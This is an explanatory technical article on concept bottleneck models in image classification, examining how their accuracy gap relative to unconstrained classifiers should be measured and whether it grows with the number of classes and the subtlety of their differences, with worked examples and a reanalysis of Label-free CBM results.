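# Does the accuracy gap of concept bottleneck models grow with the number of classes and the subtlety of their differences?

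## What is the accuracy gap of a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores an image on concepts people can name, such as "red plumage" or "cone-shaped beak", and then picks a class from those scores alone. People can read the scores to see why the model chose a class, and can correct a wrong score to see how the prediction changes. A CBM tends to classify fewer images correctly than a network without the concept step, and the difference in accuracy is the accuracy gap.

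Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues wrote in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) that the accuracy loss is often significant, "especially on more complex datasets". "Complex" could mean many classes, or classes that are hard to tell apart. Whether the gap grows with either is hard to establish, partly because papers differ in which accuracies they subtract to calculate it.

### From image to class

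The name comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea back to attribute-based classifiers of 2009. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a class. Most recent models split g in two. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, therefore lay out a longer chain:

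image → features → concept scores → class

A pretrained network, called the backbone, produces the features, a long vector of numbers that mean little individually. A second map turns the features into concept scores. The last layer, which is linear in most CBMs, computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest sum.

For example, a toy model might score a photograph of a northern cardinal on five concepts: 0.9 for red plumage, 0.1 for black wings, 0.8 for a cone-shaped beak, 0.7 for a crest and 0.4 for a long tail. Its last layer uses these scores to choose between two species, with weights of 2, −1, 1, 1 and 0 for the cardinal and −2, 2, −1, −1 and 0 for the American crow. The weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.2 for the cardinal and −3.1 for the crow, so the model predicts "cardinal", mostly because of the red plumage.

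The last step uses only those five scores, so it loses everything else in the photograph, such as the background, the size of the bird and the exact shade of red. A model without the bottleneck can still use all of it. According to Knab and colleagues, the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy if the image holds no information about the class beyond what the concept scores provide. Few concept sets meet this condition. When one doesn't, either accuracy drops or the scores carry extra information about the class, which researchers call leakage.

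### Where the concepts come from

The oldest source of concept labels is human labelling. Koh and colleagues used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for traits like wing colour and beak shape. The raw labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as black-winged, every crow got that label. All birds of a species therefore share one list of attributes in training. These labels are expensive, and most image datasets don't have them.

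Getting the list of concepts from a language model is cheaper. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list, for each class, the most important features for recognising it, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. They removed phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another phrase, or a poor match for every training image. They scored the remaining phrases with CLIP, which places images and text in one space, where the closeness of an image and a phrase measures how well they match. They then trained a map from the backbone's features to scores that rise and fall with CLIP's, so the backbone can be any network.

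Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. They collected 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, cut them into short phrases, removed the class names and kept a fixed number of phrases per class, chosen to be distinctive and varied. LaBo uses the CLIP match between an image and a phrase as the concept score, with no trained map in between.

A CLIP score is a rough guide to whether an image contains a concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the scores of images with and without a given concept on three datasets. It reports that CLIP often scored the images without the concept higher, with failure rates of 40 to 50%. The rate on CUB was 50%, about what random guessing would give.

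The third source is the data itself. Here the order is reversed, and an algorithm finds recurring patterns before they are named. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoverThenName, in which a sparse autoencoder reconstructs each CLIP feature vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry becomes a concept and is given the name closest to it in CLIP's space. These concepts probably preserve more of what the backbone encodes, since they come directly from its features, but are probably harder for a person to verify.

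### What the CBM is up against

Two kinds of unconstrained model serve as the yardstick. One is a network that learns the task end to end. Koh and colleagues trained such a "standard model" on CUB with the same architecture as their CBMs and no concept labels, and it misclassified 17.5% of the test birds. Their best CBM, which learned concepts and species jointly, misclassified 19.9%, so the gap was 2.4 percentage points. When they trained the concept step first and the species step afterwards, the error was 24.3% and the gap 6.8 points. Same birds, same 112 attributes, same pretrained network, and the gap nearly triples with the order of training. (Joint training lets the model bend its concept scores towards whatever separates the species.)

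The other baseline is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone's features. Yang and colleagues use it as their primary baseline, and Tapli and colleagues define the accuracy gap relative to it. The comparison is clean because the CBM and the probe start from the same features and only the CBM has to classify through concepts. Fine-tuning the backbone changes the baseline, however. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both an ordinary CLIP probe and one with a fine-tuned encoder, so every CBM in that comparison has two gaps.

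The most important requirement for measuring the gap is that both models use the same backbone. Tapli and colleagues report results on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. With an older ResNet backbone, the probe reached 91.30% and the CBM, with concept targets from CLIP, reached 89.16%, a gap of 2.1 points. With the stronger Perception Encoder, the figures were 96.56% and 95.84%, a gap of 0.7 points. Mixing the backbones would give very different gaps on the same dataset: −4.5 points between the older probe and the newer CBM, and 7.4 points between the newer probe and the older CBM.

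The backbone also matters more on some datasets than on others. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applied one CBM recipe to three backbones. Accuracy ranged from 69.70% to 84.39% on CUB, but only from 77.95% to 80.30% on ImageNet. A difference between one paper's CUB result and another's ImageNet result may therefore come mostly from the backbones. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a cleaner design, with the same backbones and the same training and test split for nine CBMs and a linear probe.

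Even models with the same backbone can differ slightly in the features they use. CLIP's final projection compresses its image features into the space it shares with text, and concept scores have to be computed in that space. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that the probe accuracies it takes from Yang and colleagues come from features before the projection, whereas its own classifier uses features after it. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from the projection rather than the concepts.

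The gap can also be negative. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.35% accuracy with one training image per class, compared with 51.69% for the linear probe, but with all the training images it reached 85.72%, compared with the probe's 87.38%. LaBo has a large advantage with one image per class because its initial weights tie each class to the concepts GPT-3 listed for it. The gap therefore also depends on the number of training images per class, even when the classes are the same.

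### Four ways to measure the gap

Write U for the accuracy of the unconstrained model and C for the accuracy of the CBM, both as fractions of the test images. There are four reasonable ways to express the difference:

- Accuracy gap in percentage points: 100 × (U − C)
- Share of accuracy retained: C / U
- Relative error increase: (U − C) / (1 − U)
- Log-odds gap: ln(U / (1 − U)) − ln(C / (1 − C))

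Most papers report the first measure or give the numbers needed to calculate it. The second is the fraction of the unconstrained model's accuracy that the bottleneck model keeps. The third is the number of mistakes the bottleneck adds for each one the unconstrained model makes. The fourth, the log-odds gap, is the logarithm of the factor by which the bottleneck shrinks the odds of a correct answer. These odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1.

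*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compares 16 networks across 12 datasets of very different difficulty using log-odds, because one extra point of accuracy means something different at 50% than at 99%. Two invented datasets, each with a gap of exactly two points, illustrate this.

| Measure | 90% falls to 88% | 50% falls to 48% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy gap | 2 points | 2 points |
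| Share of accuracy retained | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Relative error increase | 20% | 4% |
| Log-odds gap | 0.205 | 0.080 |

The bottleneck raises the number of errors per hundred from 10 to 12 on the easy dataset, a 20% increase, and from 50 to 52 on the hard one, a 4% increase. The damage is greater on the easy dataset when measured by relative error or log-odds, but greater on the hard one when measured by the share of accuracy retained.

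That disagreement matters here because models often all score lower on tasks with more classes or subtler differences between them. If the gap in points stayed constant as accuracy fell, the share of accuracy retained and the relative error increase would both fall, so the bottleneck would look worse on harder tasks by the first measure and better by the second. Reporting only one of these measures therefore partly determines the answer.

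Log-odds is the best of the four measures for comparing gaps across datasets, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues give. Relative error is too sensitive to small changes when accuracy is high. If the unconstrained model is right 99% of the time, losing half a percentage point means 50% more errors. Percentage points are still the natural unit for deciding whether to use a CBM on a particular task.

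### The datasets and what they mix together

The same few datasets turn up in nearly all of this research. The table gives the average number of training images per class, rounded.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Task | Coarse or fine-grained |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | everyday objects and animals | coarse |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | everyday objects and animals | coarse |
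| CUB | 200 | 30 | bird species | fine-grained |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 42 | car models | fine-grained |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 67 | aircraft variants | fine-grained |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 20 | flower types | fine-grained |
| Food-101 | 101 | 750 | dishes | fine-grained |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 1,144 | skin lesions | fine-grained |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,700–5,500 | scenes | mostly coarse |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281 | objects and animals | mostly coarse |

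The image counts depend on how a paper divides the data. Kornblith and colleagues trained on 2,040 flower images, or 20 per class, while *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* lists 5,726 for the same 102 classes, or 56 per class. The range for Places365 comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, who put its training set at between one and two million images.

The last column is a judgement. A task is fine-grained when its classes all belong to one narrow category and differ in few visible details. By that definition HAM10000 is fine-grained, like the bird and car datasets, although Yang and colleagues give it its own category and Zhao and colleagues group it with textures, satellite images and human actions as "domain-specific" tasks. "Coarse" is even less precise, because coarse datasets can also contain similar classes. ImageNet has both oranges and lemons, and Places365 has separate classes for mountains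 and snowy mountains. Oikarinen and colleagues chose these pairs to show how their model tells similar classes apart.

The number of classes and the subtlety of their differences are separate properties. Seven kinds of skin lesion can be harder to tell apart than ten kinds of everyday object, and a dataset can have hundreds of classes that look nothing alike. However, the standard datasets rarely differ in only one property. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many images per class. FGVC-Aircraft has the same number of classes as CIFAR-100, with subtler differences between them, but it also has about an eighth as many images per class.

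The concept set tends to grow with the number of classes. Oikarinen and colleagues used 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for ImageNet, because each additional class added its own phrases. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) reports that its classifier did less well on ImageNet and PASCAL-Part, which have many more classes and concepts than the other datasets it tried, and attributes this to the broader concept set. That may be right, but the larger number of classes could produce the same result.

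## Why would more classes or subtler distinctions widen the gap?

A yes-or-no concept splits a set of classes into two groups. A second concept can split each group again, so m concepts can tell apart at most 2^m classes. A task with K classes therefore needs at least log₂ K concepts, rounded up. This minimum is 4 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 8 for the 200 bird species of CUB and 10 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues use it as a benchmark and mark down a model's accuracy as its number of concepts rises above the minimum.

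Actual concept sets are much larger than the minimum. CUB, for example, has 112 attributes, 14 times the minimum for its 200 classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 raises the minimum by only six concepts, so class count alone uses little of the capacity of a 100-concept bottleneck.

The minimum assumes that each concept splits the classes as evenly as possible, which few real concepts do. In *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*, Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues (2026) studied random yes-or-no tests instead. They proved that, if the data have enough dimensions, 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) random tests give every class a different list of answers with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 classes and a probability of 99%, this is 27 tests, still far fewer than 100.

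Classifiers can still confuse species whose attribute lists differ. All 200 species in CUB have different lists, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers using human annotations of individual photographs identified the right species only about 37% of the time.

### When the concepts leave the class uncertain

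Fano's inequality sets a floor on the error rate of any classifier whose input leaves some doubt about the class. Information theory measures that doubt in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If K classes are equally likely, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image is log₂ K bits. If the concept scores remove I of those bits on average, then:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K

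In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) state the inequality for the information that the prediction carries about the class. It also holds for the information that the concept scores carry, because a prediction that depends only on the scores can't carry more information about the class than they do.

For example, suppose the scores supply 6 bits. With 10 classes, the full uncertainty is only 3.3 bits, so 6 bits is more than enough. With 200 classes, the uncertainty is 7.6 bits, and the error rate is at least 8%. With 1,000 classes, it is 10 bits, and the error rate is at least 30%. So if the supply of information is fixed, more classes mean more errors.

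But 100 concepts can supply far more than 6 bits, even when their scores are unreliable. Papageorgiou and colleagues compare each yes-or-no test to a binary digit sent over a noisy line. The line's capacity is 1 − h(p) bits per digit, where p is the probability of an error and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If each concept score is wrong 5% of the time, the capacity is 0.71 bits per concept, or 71 bits for 100 concepts. At that capacity, 1,000 classes need about 14 concepts, compared with 10 if the scores had no errors. The true number is somewhat higher, because only long lists of concepts come close to the limit.

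Capacity is a best case that requires the classes' attribute lists to differ in many places. A hundred concepts that two species share don't help tell them apart in a photograph. The harder problem for a CBM is therefore probably the similarity between the attribute lists of its closest classes.

### How often a model confuses two classes

Dietterich and Bakiri addressed a similar problem in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, long before CBMs. They gave each class a string of binary digits, trained a separate classifier for each digit, and predicted the class whose string was closest to the combined output. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. If the minimum distance between class strings is d, the closest string is still correct after up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. The method can therefore tolerate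 any three errors when d is 7, but none when d is 1 or 2.

A simple CBM can work the same way, using each class's attribute list as its string. Suppose each concept score is a yes or no that is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The model picks the class whose list has the fewest mismatches with the scores.

Now take a photograph of species A and ask how often the model prefers species B. Where the two lists agree, a wrong score adds one mismatch to both species, so it makes no difference. Only the concepts on which they differ matter, and B wins if more than half of those scores are wrong. (An even number of differing concepts can produce ties, so the examples here use odd numbers.)

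- With one differing concept, B wins whenever that score is wrong: 0.05, or 5%.
- With three, at least two must be wrong: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.
- With five, at least three must be wrong: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116, or about 0.1%.

The first term for three concepts counts the three ways exactly two scores can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are wrong. The sum for five concepts works the same way. The table extends the calculation to nine concepts, and its last column gives the number of such rivals whose confusion rates add up to that of a single rival at distance 1.

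| Differing concepts | Chance of confusing the pair | Rivals equal to one at distance 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 43 |
| 7 | 0.019% | 258 |
| 9 | 0.0033% | 1,505 |

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so we can bound the total error from many rivals by adding up the error from each. Suppose an image belongs to one of 1,000 classes, and each of the 999 rivals differs from the true class in nine concepts. Each rival beats the true class with probability 0.0000332, so the total error is at most 999 × 0.0000332 = 0.033, or 3.3%. A single rival that differs in only one concept causes more errors than all 999 of these rivals combined.

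The comparison depends on the 5% error rate. If each score is wrong 10% of the time, the close rival causes 10% error, but the bound for the 999 distant ones rises to 89%. The true figure could be much lower, because the union bound counts an image several times when several rivals beat the true class, but distance 9 no longer guarantees a low error rate. At distance 15 the bound falls back to 3.4%. With noisier concepts, classes have to be further apart for a large number of them to add little error.

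If attribute lists were random, even a large number of classes would usually differ from one another in many concepts. With 100 random concepts and 10 classes, a typical class differs from the most similar other class in about 43 concepts. With 1,000 classes, it still differs in about 34. The theorem that Papageorgiou and colleagues prove for random lists also implies that the number of concepts needed grows slowly with the number of classes. If each concept score is wrong 5% of the time, 16 concepts are enough to keep the total error below 5% for 10 classes, and 30 are enough for 1,000.

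Real lists aren't random, though. Sparrows share most of their attributes with other sparrows. Dietterich and Bakiri noted that when the positions in a string have meanings people can understand, the minimum distance between strings tends to be very low. In their example, six features describe handwritten digits, and the strings for 4 and 5 differ only in "contains curve open to left". They explain that designers often add a feature just to separate one pair of classes, so that pair differs in only one position. A CBM has the same difficulty because its concepts also have to be meaningful.

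Adding classes probably lowers a CBM's accuracy mainly when the new classes closely resemble existing ones. Adding 100 kinds of vehicle to a bird dataset should barely affect accuracy on the birds, but one more sparrow species could affect it much more, at least for the species it resembles.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. If a bird faces away from the camera, its throat, breast and belly are all hidden, and the model may get all three concepts wrong at once. If two species differ only in those three concepts, and the scores are always right or wrong together, the three are no more useful than one, and the chance of confusing the species is 5% rather than 0.7%. Dietterich and Bakiri give the same warning about their own method, which can't correct the errors if many digits are wrong at once.

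Error rates also vary between concepts, and the concepts that separate close classes may be the hardest to score. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The researchers built a CBM on six CUB attributes that differ between the species, and chose only photographs that clearly showed the relevant body parts. If each of the six concepts had an independent 5% error rate, the chance of confusing the species would be about 0.1%. Human participants working without the model were wrong 27% of the time. People aren't CBMs and may not have relied on those six attributes, but their higher error rate suggests that six listed differences can be much less useful for telling species apart in photographs than the calculation implies.

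Some assumptions are too pessimistic. Most CBMs use graded scores, which preserve the difference between a confident answer and a near-guess. Suppose two species differ in three concepts, and the scores give the right answer a probability of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. A majority vote picks the wrong species by two to one. Adding the log-odds gives −0.2 − 0.2 + 2.9 = 2.5, which strongly favours the right one. Papageorgiou and colleagues found in simulations that counting mismatches equally did substantially worse than weighting each test by its reliability. The last layer of a CBM learns its weights, so it can do some of this automatically. (Graded scores also leave room for leakage, which makes the gap look smaller for a different reason.)

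Results on CUB are consistent with the idea that the main difficulty is telling similar classes apart. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a CBM's test errors to find the pairs of species it confuses most often. The concept scores for the misclassified images in these pairs were distributed almost identically, which made the species difficult to separate. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the pairs for their high error rates, so similar scores are to be expected. It also doesn't show whether a model without the bottleneck would have separated them.

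### Distinctions with no concept

Two classes can also be at distance zero, meaning that every concept in the set applies equally to both. A model with yes-or-no concepts can then only guess between them, and is wrong half the time. More reliable concept scores don't help, because the set has no concept that separates the two classes.

Concepts seem more likely to fail to separate two classes when the differences between them are subtle. Many short phrases distinguish a bus from a frog, but two species of gull might differ in the exact shade of grey on their backs or in the proportions of the bill. A language model could easily produce "grey back", which fits both birds. A more precise description might separate them, but it could be too long for the 30-character limit that Oikarinen and colleagues set, or too fine for CLIP to score reliably.

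Human annotations can lose these details too. Koh and colleagues reduced the original CUB dataset's 312 attributes to 112. According to Saralajew and colleagues, this step removed attributes that were present in too few species after the majority vote. Removing rare attributes makes sense for training because they give the model few positive examples, but an attribute that only one or two species have may be what distinguishes them from their closest relatives. The majority vote also hides variation within a species, for example between males and females.

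### A theory of concept sets

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, put both the size of the concept set and its missing information into one formula. They treat the backbone's features as a space with d dimensions and each concept as a direction in it. The correct output is a linear function of the features, and the CBM has to approximate it using only the directions that its concepts cover. Its expected error R_C, measured as a squared difference rather than as a share of misclassified images, is:

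R_C = (1 − n(d − m) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) × R_U + n(1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) × ε

Here n is the number of training images, m is the number of concepts, and R_U is the expected error of a linear model trained directly on the features. The misspecification ε measures the part of the correct function that lies outside the directions the concepts cover.

The first term is smaller than R_U whenever m is smaller than d. A short concept set leaves fewer weights to estimate, so the CBM can learn more from the same images. The second term is the error due to missing information, and it grows with the number of images. If ε is zero, the CBM has the lower expected error, and the best concept set is the smallest one that keeps ε at zero.

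For example, with 512 features, 100 concepts and 51 training images, the CBM has the lower expected error as long as the concepts miss less than about 38% of the correct function, measured by its squared weights. This limit falls to 27% with 256 images and 7% with 460. With 512 images, the unconstrained model reaches zero error because the theory assumes noiseless labels, while the CBM still has an error of ε.

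Koh and colleagues had derived a related result for a linear setting in which the concepts capture all the information needed to predict the target. In that setting, a CBM that learns its two steps separately comes closer to the best possible error than a standard model does if there are few concepts compared with input dimensions and the concepts are much less noisy than the target. Both results explain how a bottleneck can help when data are scarce.

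Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the predictions with CLIP features and concepts from GPT-4. On CIFAR-10, smaller concept sets did better with few training images and larger sets did better with many, as the formula predicts. They also compared a CBM with a linear probe on CUB, Food-101 and a dataset of 47 textures. On all three, the CBM did better with fewer than 10 images per class, but the probe overtook it as images were added.

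The theory assumes that the features vary equally in all directions, and its formula only applies when there are no more training images than feature dimensions. Most of the standard datasets have far more images than that. The theory also treats scoring errors separately. When one concept score is noisy, the last layer learns too small a weight for it, and the weights of the other concepts shift as well. If the noise varies as much as the concept itself, the weight is half what it should be. This could be especially harmful for similar classes, because telling them apart may depend on a single concept.

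The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the result only indirectly, for example if a larger or more subtle task raises ε. That could happen, since the authors note that no human concept set may be good enough when people lack expertise about some of the relevant features. But adding concepts can also reduce ε. *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that in a linear bottleneck with random concept directions, the expected approximation error reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features. Tasks with more classes usually come with more concepts, so ε could rise or fall. None of these experiments varied the number of classes or their similarity while holding everything else fixed.

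### The unconstrained model finds these tasks harder too

The arguments so far explain why a CBM would make more errors. But the accuracy gap grows only if the CBM loses more accuracy than the unconstrained model, which also loses a lot. The linear probe that Zhao and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 88.5% on CIFAR-10, 69.8% on CIFAR-100 and 42.5% on FGVC-Aircraft. The last two datasets both have 100 classes, so class count doesn't explain the 27-point difference between them. The finer distinctions in FGVC-Aircraft probably explain much of it, although that dataset also has far fewer images per class.

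Fano's inequality also applies to the probe, with the information in the features in place of the information in the concept scores. The scores are computed from the features, so they can't contain more information about the class, and the best possible classifier on the scores can't beat the best possible classifier on the features. But the inequality only gives a separate lower bound on each model's error, and both bounds can rise without the gap between the actual error rates growing.

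The gap widens with pairs of classes that the features separate but the concepts don't. If the probe confuses two gulls 5% of the time and the CBM is at chance, the gap on that pair is 45 points. Pairs that both models get right, such as a bus and a frog, add nothing to the gap. Two aircraft variants that look identical from the outside also add nothing to it, because both models are at chance and make equally many errors.

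The gap might rise and then fall as classes become more alike. The features could capture moderately subtle differences that the concepts miss, while both could miss extremely subtle ones. A stronger backbone would move the peak towards subtler differences, and a better concept set would lower the peak.

A gap measured in percentage points could grow entirely because the task is harder for every model. If the bottleneck doubled every error rate, the gap would be 2 points on a task with 2% error and 20 points on one with 20%. To show that the bottleneck itself works less well with more classes, an experiment would have to add classes that are close together in the concepts but still well separated in the backbone's features.

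## What did the first comparison from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet find?

Oikarinen and colleagues were describing earlier models when they wrote that CBMs lose more accuracy on complex datasets. Their paper includes results for one of these models, Post-hoc CBM, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in 2022. With concepts from CLIP, it was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained model on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

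They designed Label-free CBM to reduce this loss without human concept labels. It was the first CBM they knew of that worked at the scale of ImageNet. They tested it on five datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes, and several later papers copy the results.

### How Label-free CBM works

Building the model takes four steps.

1. **Make a list of concepts.** In one run on CIFAR-10, GPT-3 produced 177 phrases. The filters removed 3 that were too long, 10 that were too close to a class name (such as "a car"), 10 near-duplicates and 7 that CLIP barely matched to any image (such as "a mechanic"). That left 147.

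2. **Record features and CLIP scores.** The backbone and CLIP each process every training image once.

3. **Train the concept layer.** This layer learns weighted sums of the backbone's features that follow CLIP's scores.

4. **Train the last layer.** This layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, using only a few concepts for each class.

The third step needs a way to measure how closely two lists of scores agree. Write q for a concept's scores across the images and p for CLIP's, after shifting and scaling both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The similarity is:

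sim(q, p) = Σ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (√(Σ qᵢ⁶) × √(Σ pᵢ⁶))

This is an ordinary cosine similarity, except that it first cubes every score. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27, while an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1. The concept layer therefore learns mostly from images that match the phrase unusually well or badly. After training, the method drops any concept whose similarity to CLIP is below 0.45 on validation images. In the CIFAR-10 run, this removed five more concepts, including "a coffee mug", and left 142. (The model in the main comparison had 128.)

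In the fourth step, training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the weights, λ × (0.99 × the sum of their absolute values + 0.005 × the sum of their squares). The absolute-value term pushes many weights to exactly zero. The researchers chose λ so that each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights. The ImageNet model had 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million.

The fourth step is the first to use the images' class labels, except on two of the five datasets, where the backbone had already been trained on those labels.

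### Four measures, four rankings

The table compares Label-free CBM with an unconstrained model with an ordinary, dense last layer. The accuracies are from Oikarinen and colleagues, who took the unconstrained CIFAR results from earlier work, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Classes | Unconstrained | CBM | Gap, points | Accuracy retained | Relative error increase | Log-odds gap |
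|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.80% | 86.40% | 2.4 | 97.3% | 21.4% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.10% | 65.13% | 5.0 | 92.9% | 16.6% | 0.23 |
| CUB | 200 | 76.70% | 74.31% | 2.4 | 96.9% | 10.3% | 0.13 |
| Places365 | 365 | 48.56% | 43.68% | 4.9 | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.13% | 71.95% | 4.2 | 94.5% | 17.5% | 0.22 |

In percentage points, the gap doesn't rise steadily with the number of classes. It is the same on CUB as on CIFAR-10, although CUB has 20 times as many classes, and it is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Subtle differences between classes don't seem to widen the gap either, since CUB is the only fine-grained dataset of the five and has one of the two smallest gaps.

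The bottleneck does the most damage on CIFAR-10, the simplest task, when measured by the relative increase in error. It adds about one error for every five the unconstrained model makes on CIFAR-10, but fewer than one for every ten on Places365. When measured by the share of accuracy retained, CIFAR-10 is the least affected and Places365 the most. The two measures disagree because the unconstrained model already gets more than half of the Places365 images wrong.

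On the four datasets other than CUB, the log-odds gap is between 0.20 and 0.23, which means the bottleneck lowers the odds of a correct answer by 18 to 20%, whether there are 10 classes or 1,000. On CUB it lowers them by only 12%. Accuracy on CUB varied by about 0.3 points across repeated training runs, which changes the log-odds gap by 0.015, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

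The rank correlation between class count and damage depends on how the damage is measured. It is 1 if the damage rises with every increase in class count and −1 if it always falls. For these five datasets, it is 0.5 by the share of accuracy lost, 0.1 by percentage points, −0.4 by relative error and −0.5 by log-odds. Five datasets are too few for any of these values to be good evidence of a trend.

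Taken at face value, the log-odds column is evidence against the idea that more classes or subtler differences widen the gap. But the comparison has two problems. The CBM has a sparse last layer and the unconstrained model doesn't, and the backbone changes between datasets.

### How much of the gap comes from sparsity?

The gap in the table combines the effects of two restrictions. The CBM has to use concepts, and it can use only about 30 of them per class. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained CBMs with a dense last layer, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

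| Dataset | CBM with a dense last layer | Points lost by adding concepts | Further points lost by making the last layer sparse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.50% | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.93% | 2.17 | 2.80 |
| CUB | 74.25% | 2.45 | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 48.25% | 0.31 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 74.09% | 2.04 | 2.14 |

Nearly all of the gap on Places365 comes from the limit on concepts per class. On CUB, the limit does not lower accuracy, and the researchers report that the dense model overfits there. Without the limit, CUB has the largest gap of the five datasets in both percentage points and log-odds, though it is only slightly larger than ImageNet's.

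The dense results are a weak test of the concepts. Tapli and colleagues point out that Label-free CBM's two linear layers together amount to a single linear classifier on the backbone's features. The Places365 model also has more concepts than its backbone has features, so a dense last layer could do almost anything a linear probe can. The researchers themselves call the dense model practically uninterpretable.

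Some of the remaining loss may come from missing concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues traced their ImageNet model's mistakes to four causes: wrong or ambiguous labels, missing concepts, wrong concept scores and wrong weights in the last layer. They illustrate missing concepts with a barn spider that the model took for a European garden spider, and note that telling two species of snake apart may depend on patterns that are hard to put into words. Missing concepts should cause more errors when the differences between classes are subtler, but the paper doesn't give the number of errors from each cause.

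Wrong weights are easier to fix. The researchers changed ten weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

Replacing GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts about words, lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 points on four of the datasets, but on CUB accuracy fell from 74.31% to 2.19%. ConceptNet has no useful entries for names like "Groove billed Ani". A general source of concepts can therefore fail on a specialised dataset, although the cause here is rare names rather than similar-looking birds.

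### The comparison with a sparse unconstrained model

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained unconstrained models with a sparse last layer that uses only 25 to 35 backbone features per class. The CBM is often more accurate than these models, so several gaps are negative.

| Dataset | Backbone | Sparse unconstrained model | CBM | Gap, points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 82.96% | 86.40% | −3.4 |
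| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 58.34% | 65.13% | −6.8 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 75.96% | 74.31% | 1.7 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 38.46% | 43.68% | −5.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 74.35% | 71.95% | 2.4 |

The CBM is less accurate only on CUB, which has the subtlest differences between classes, and on ImageNet, which has the most classes. The researchers conclude from the similar accuracies that the CBM "does not reduce accuracy", but the pattern could also reflect an effect of complexity.

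However, those are also the only two datasets whose backbone had already trained on the same task. The researchers used different backbones to match earlier work on CIFAR and CUB. But because the backbone changes along with the dataset, these results can't show which of them made the CBM lose.

The effect of sparsity on accuracy suggests that the backbone matters a great deal. Limiting the unconstrained model to about 30 features per class lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 11.8 on CIFAR-100 and 10.1 on Places365, but by only 0.7 on CUB and 1.8 on ImageNet.

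A network trained end to end on a task adapts its features to that task's classes, so a few dozen features can be enough to recognise each class. On an unfamiliar task, the useful information is probably spread across many more features, and a sparse layer has to leave out most of them. The CBM avoids much of this loss because its limit applies to concept scores, each of which is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features. Even 30 concepts can therefore draw on all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

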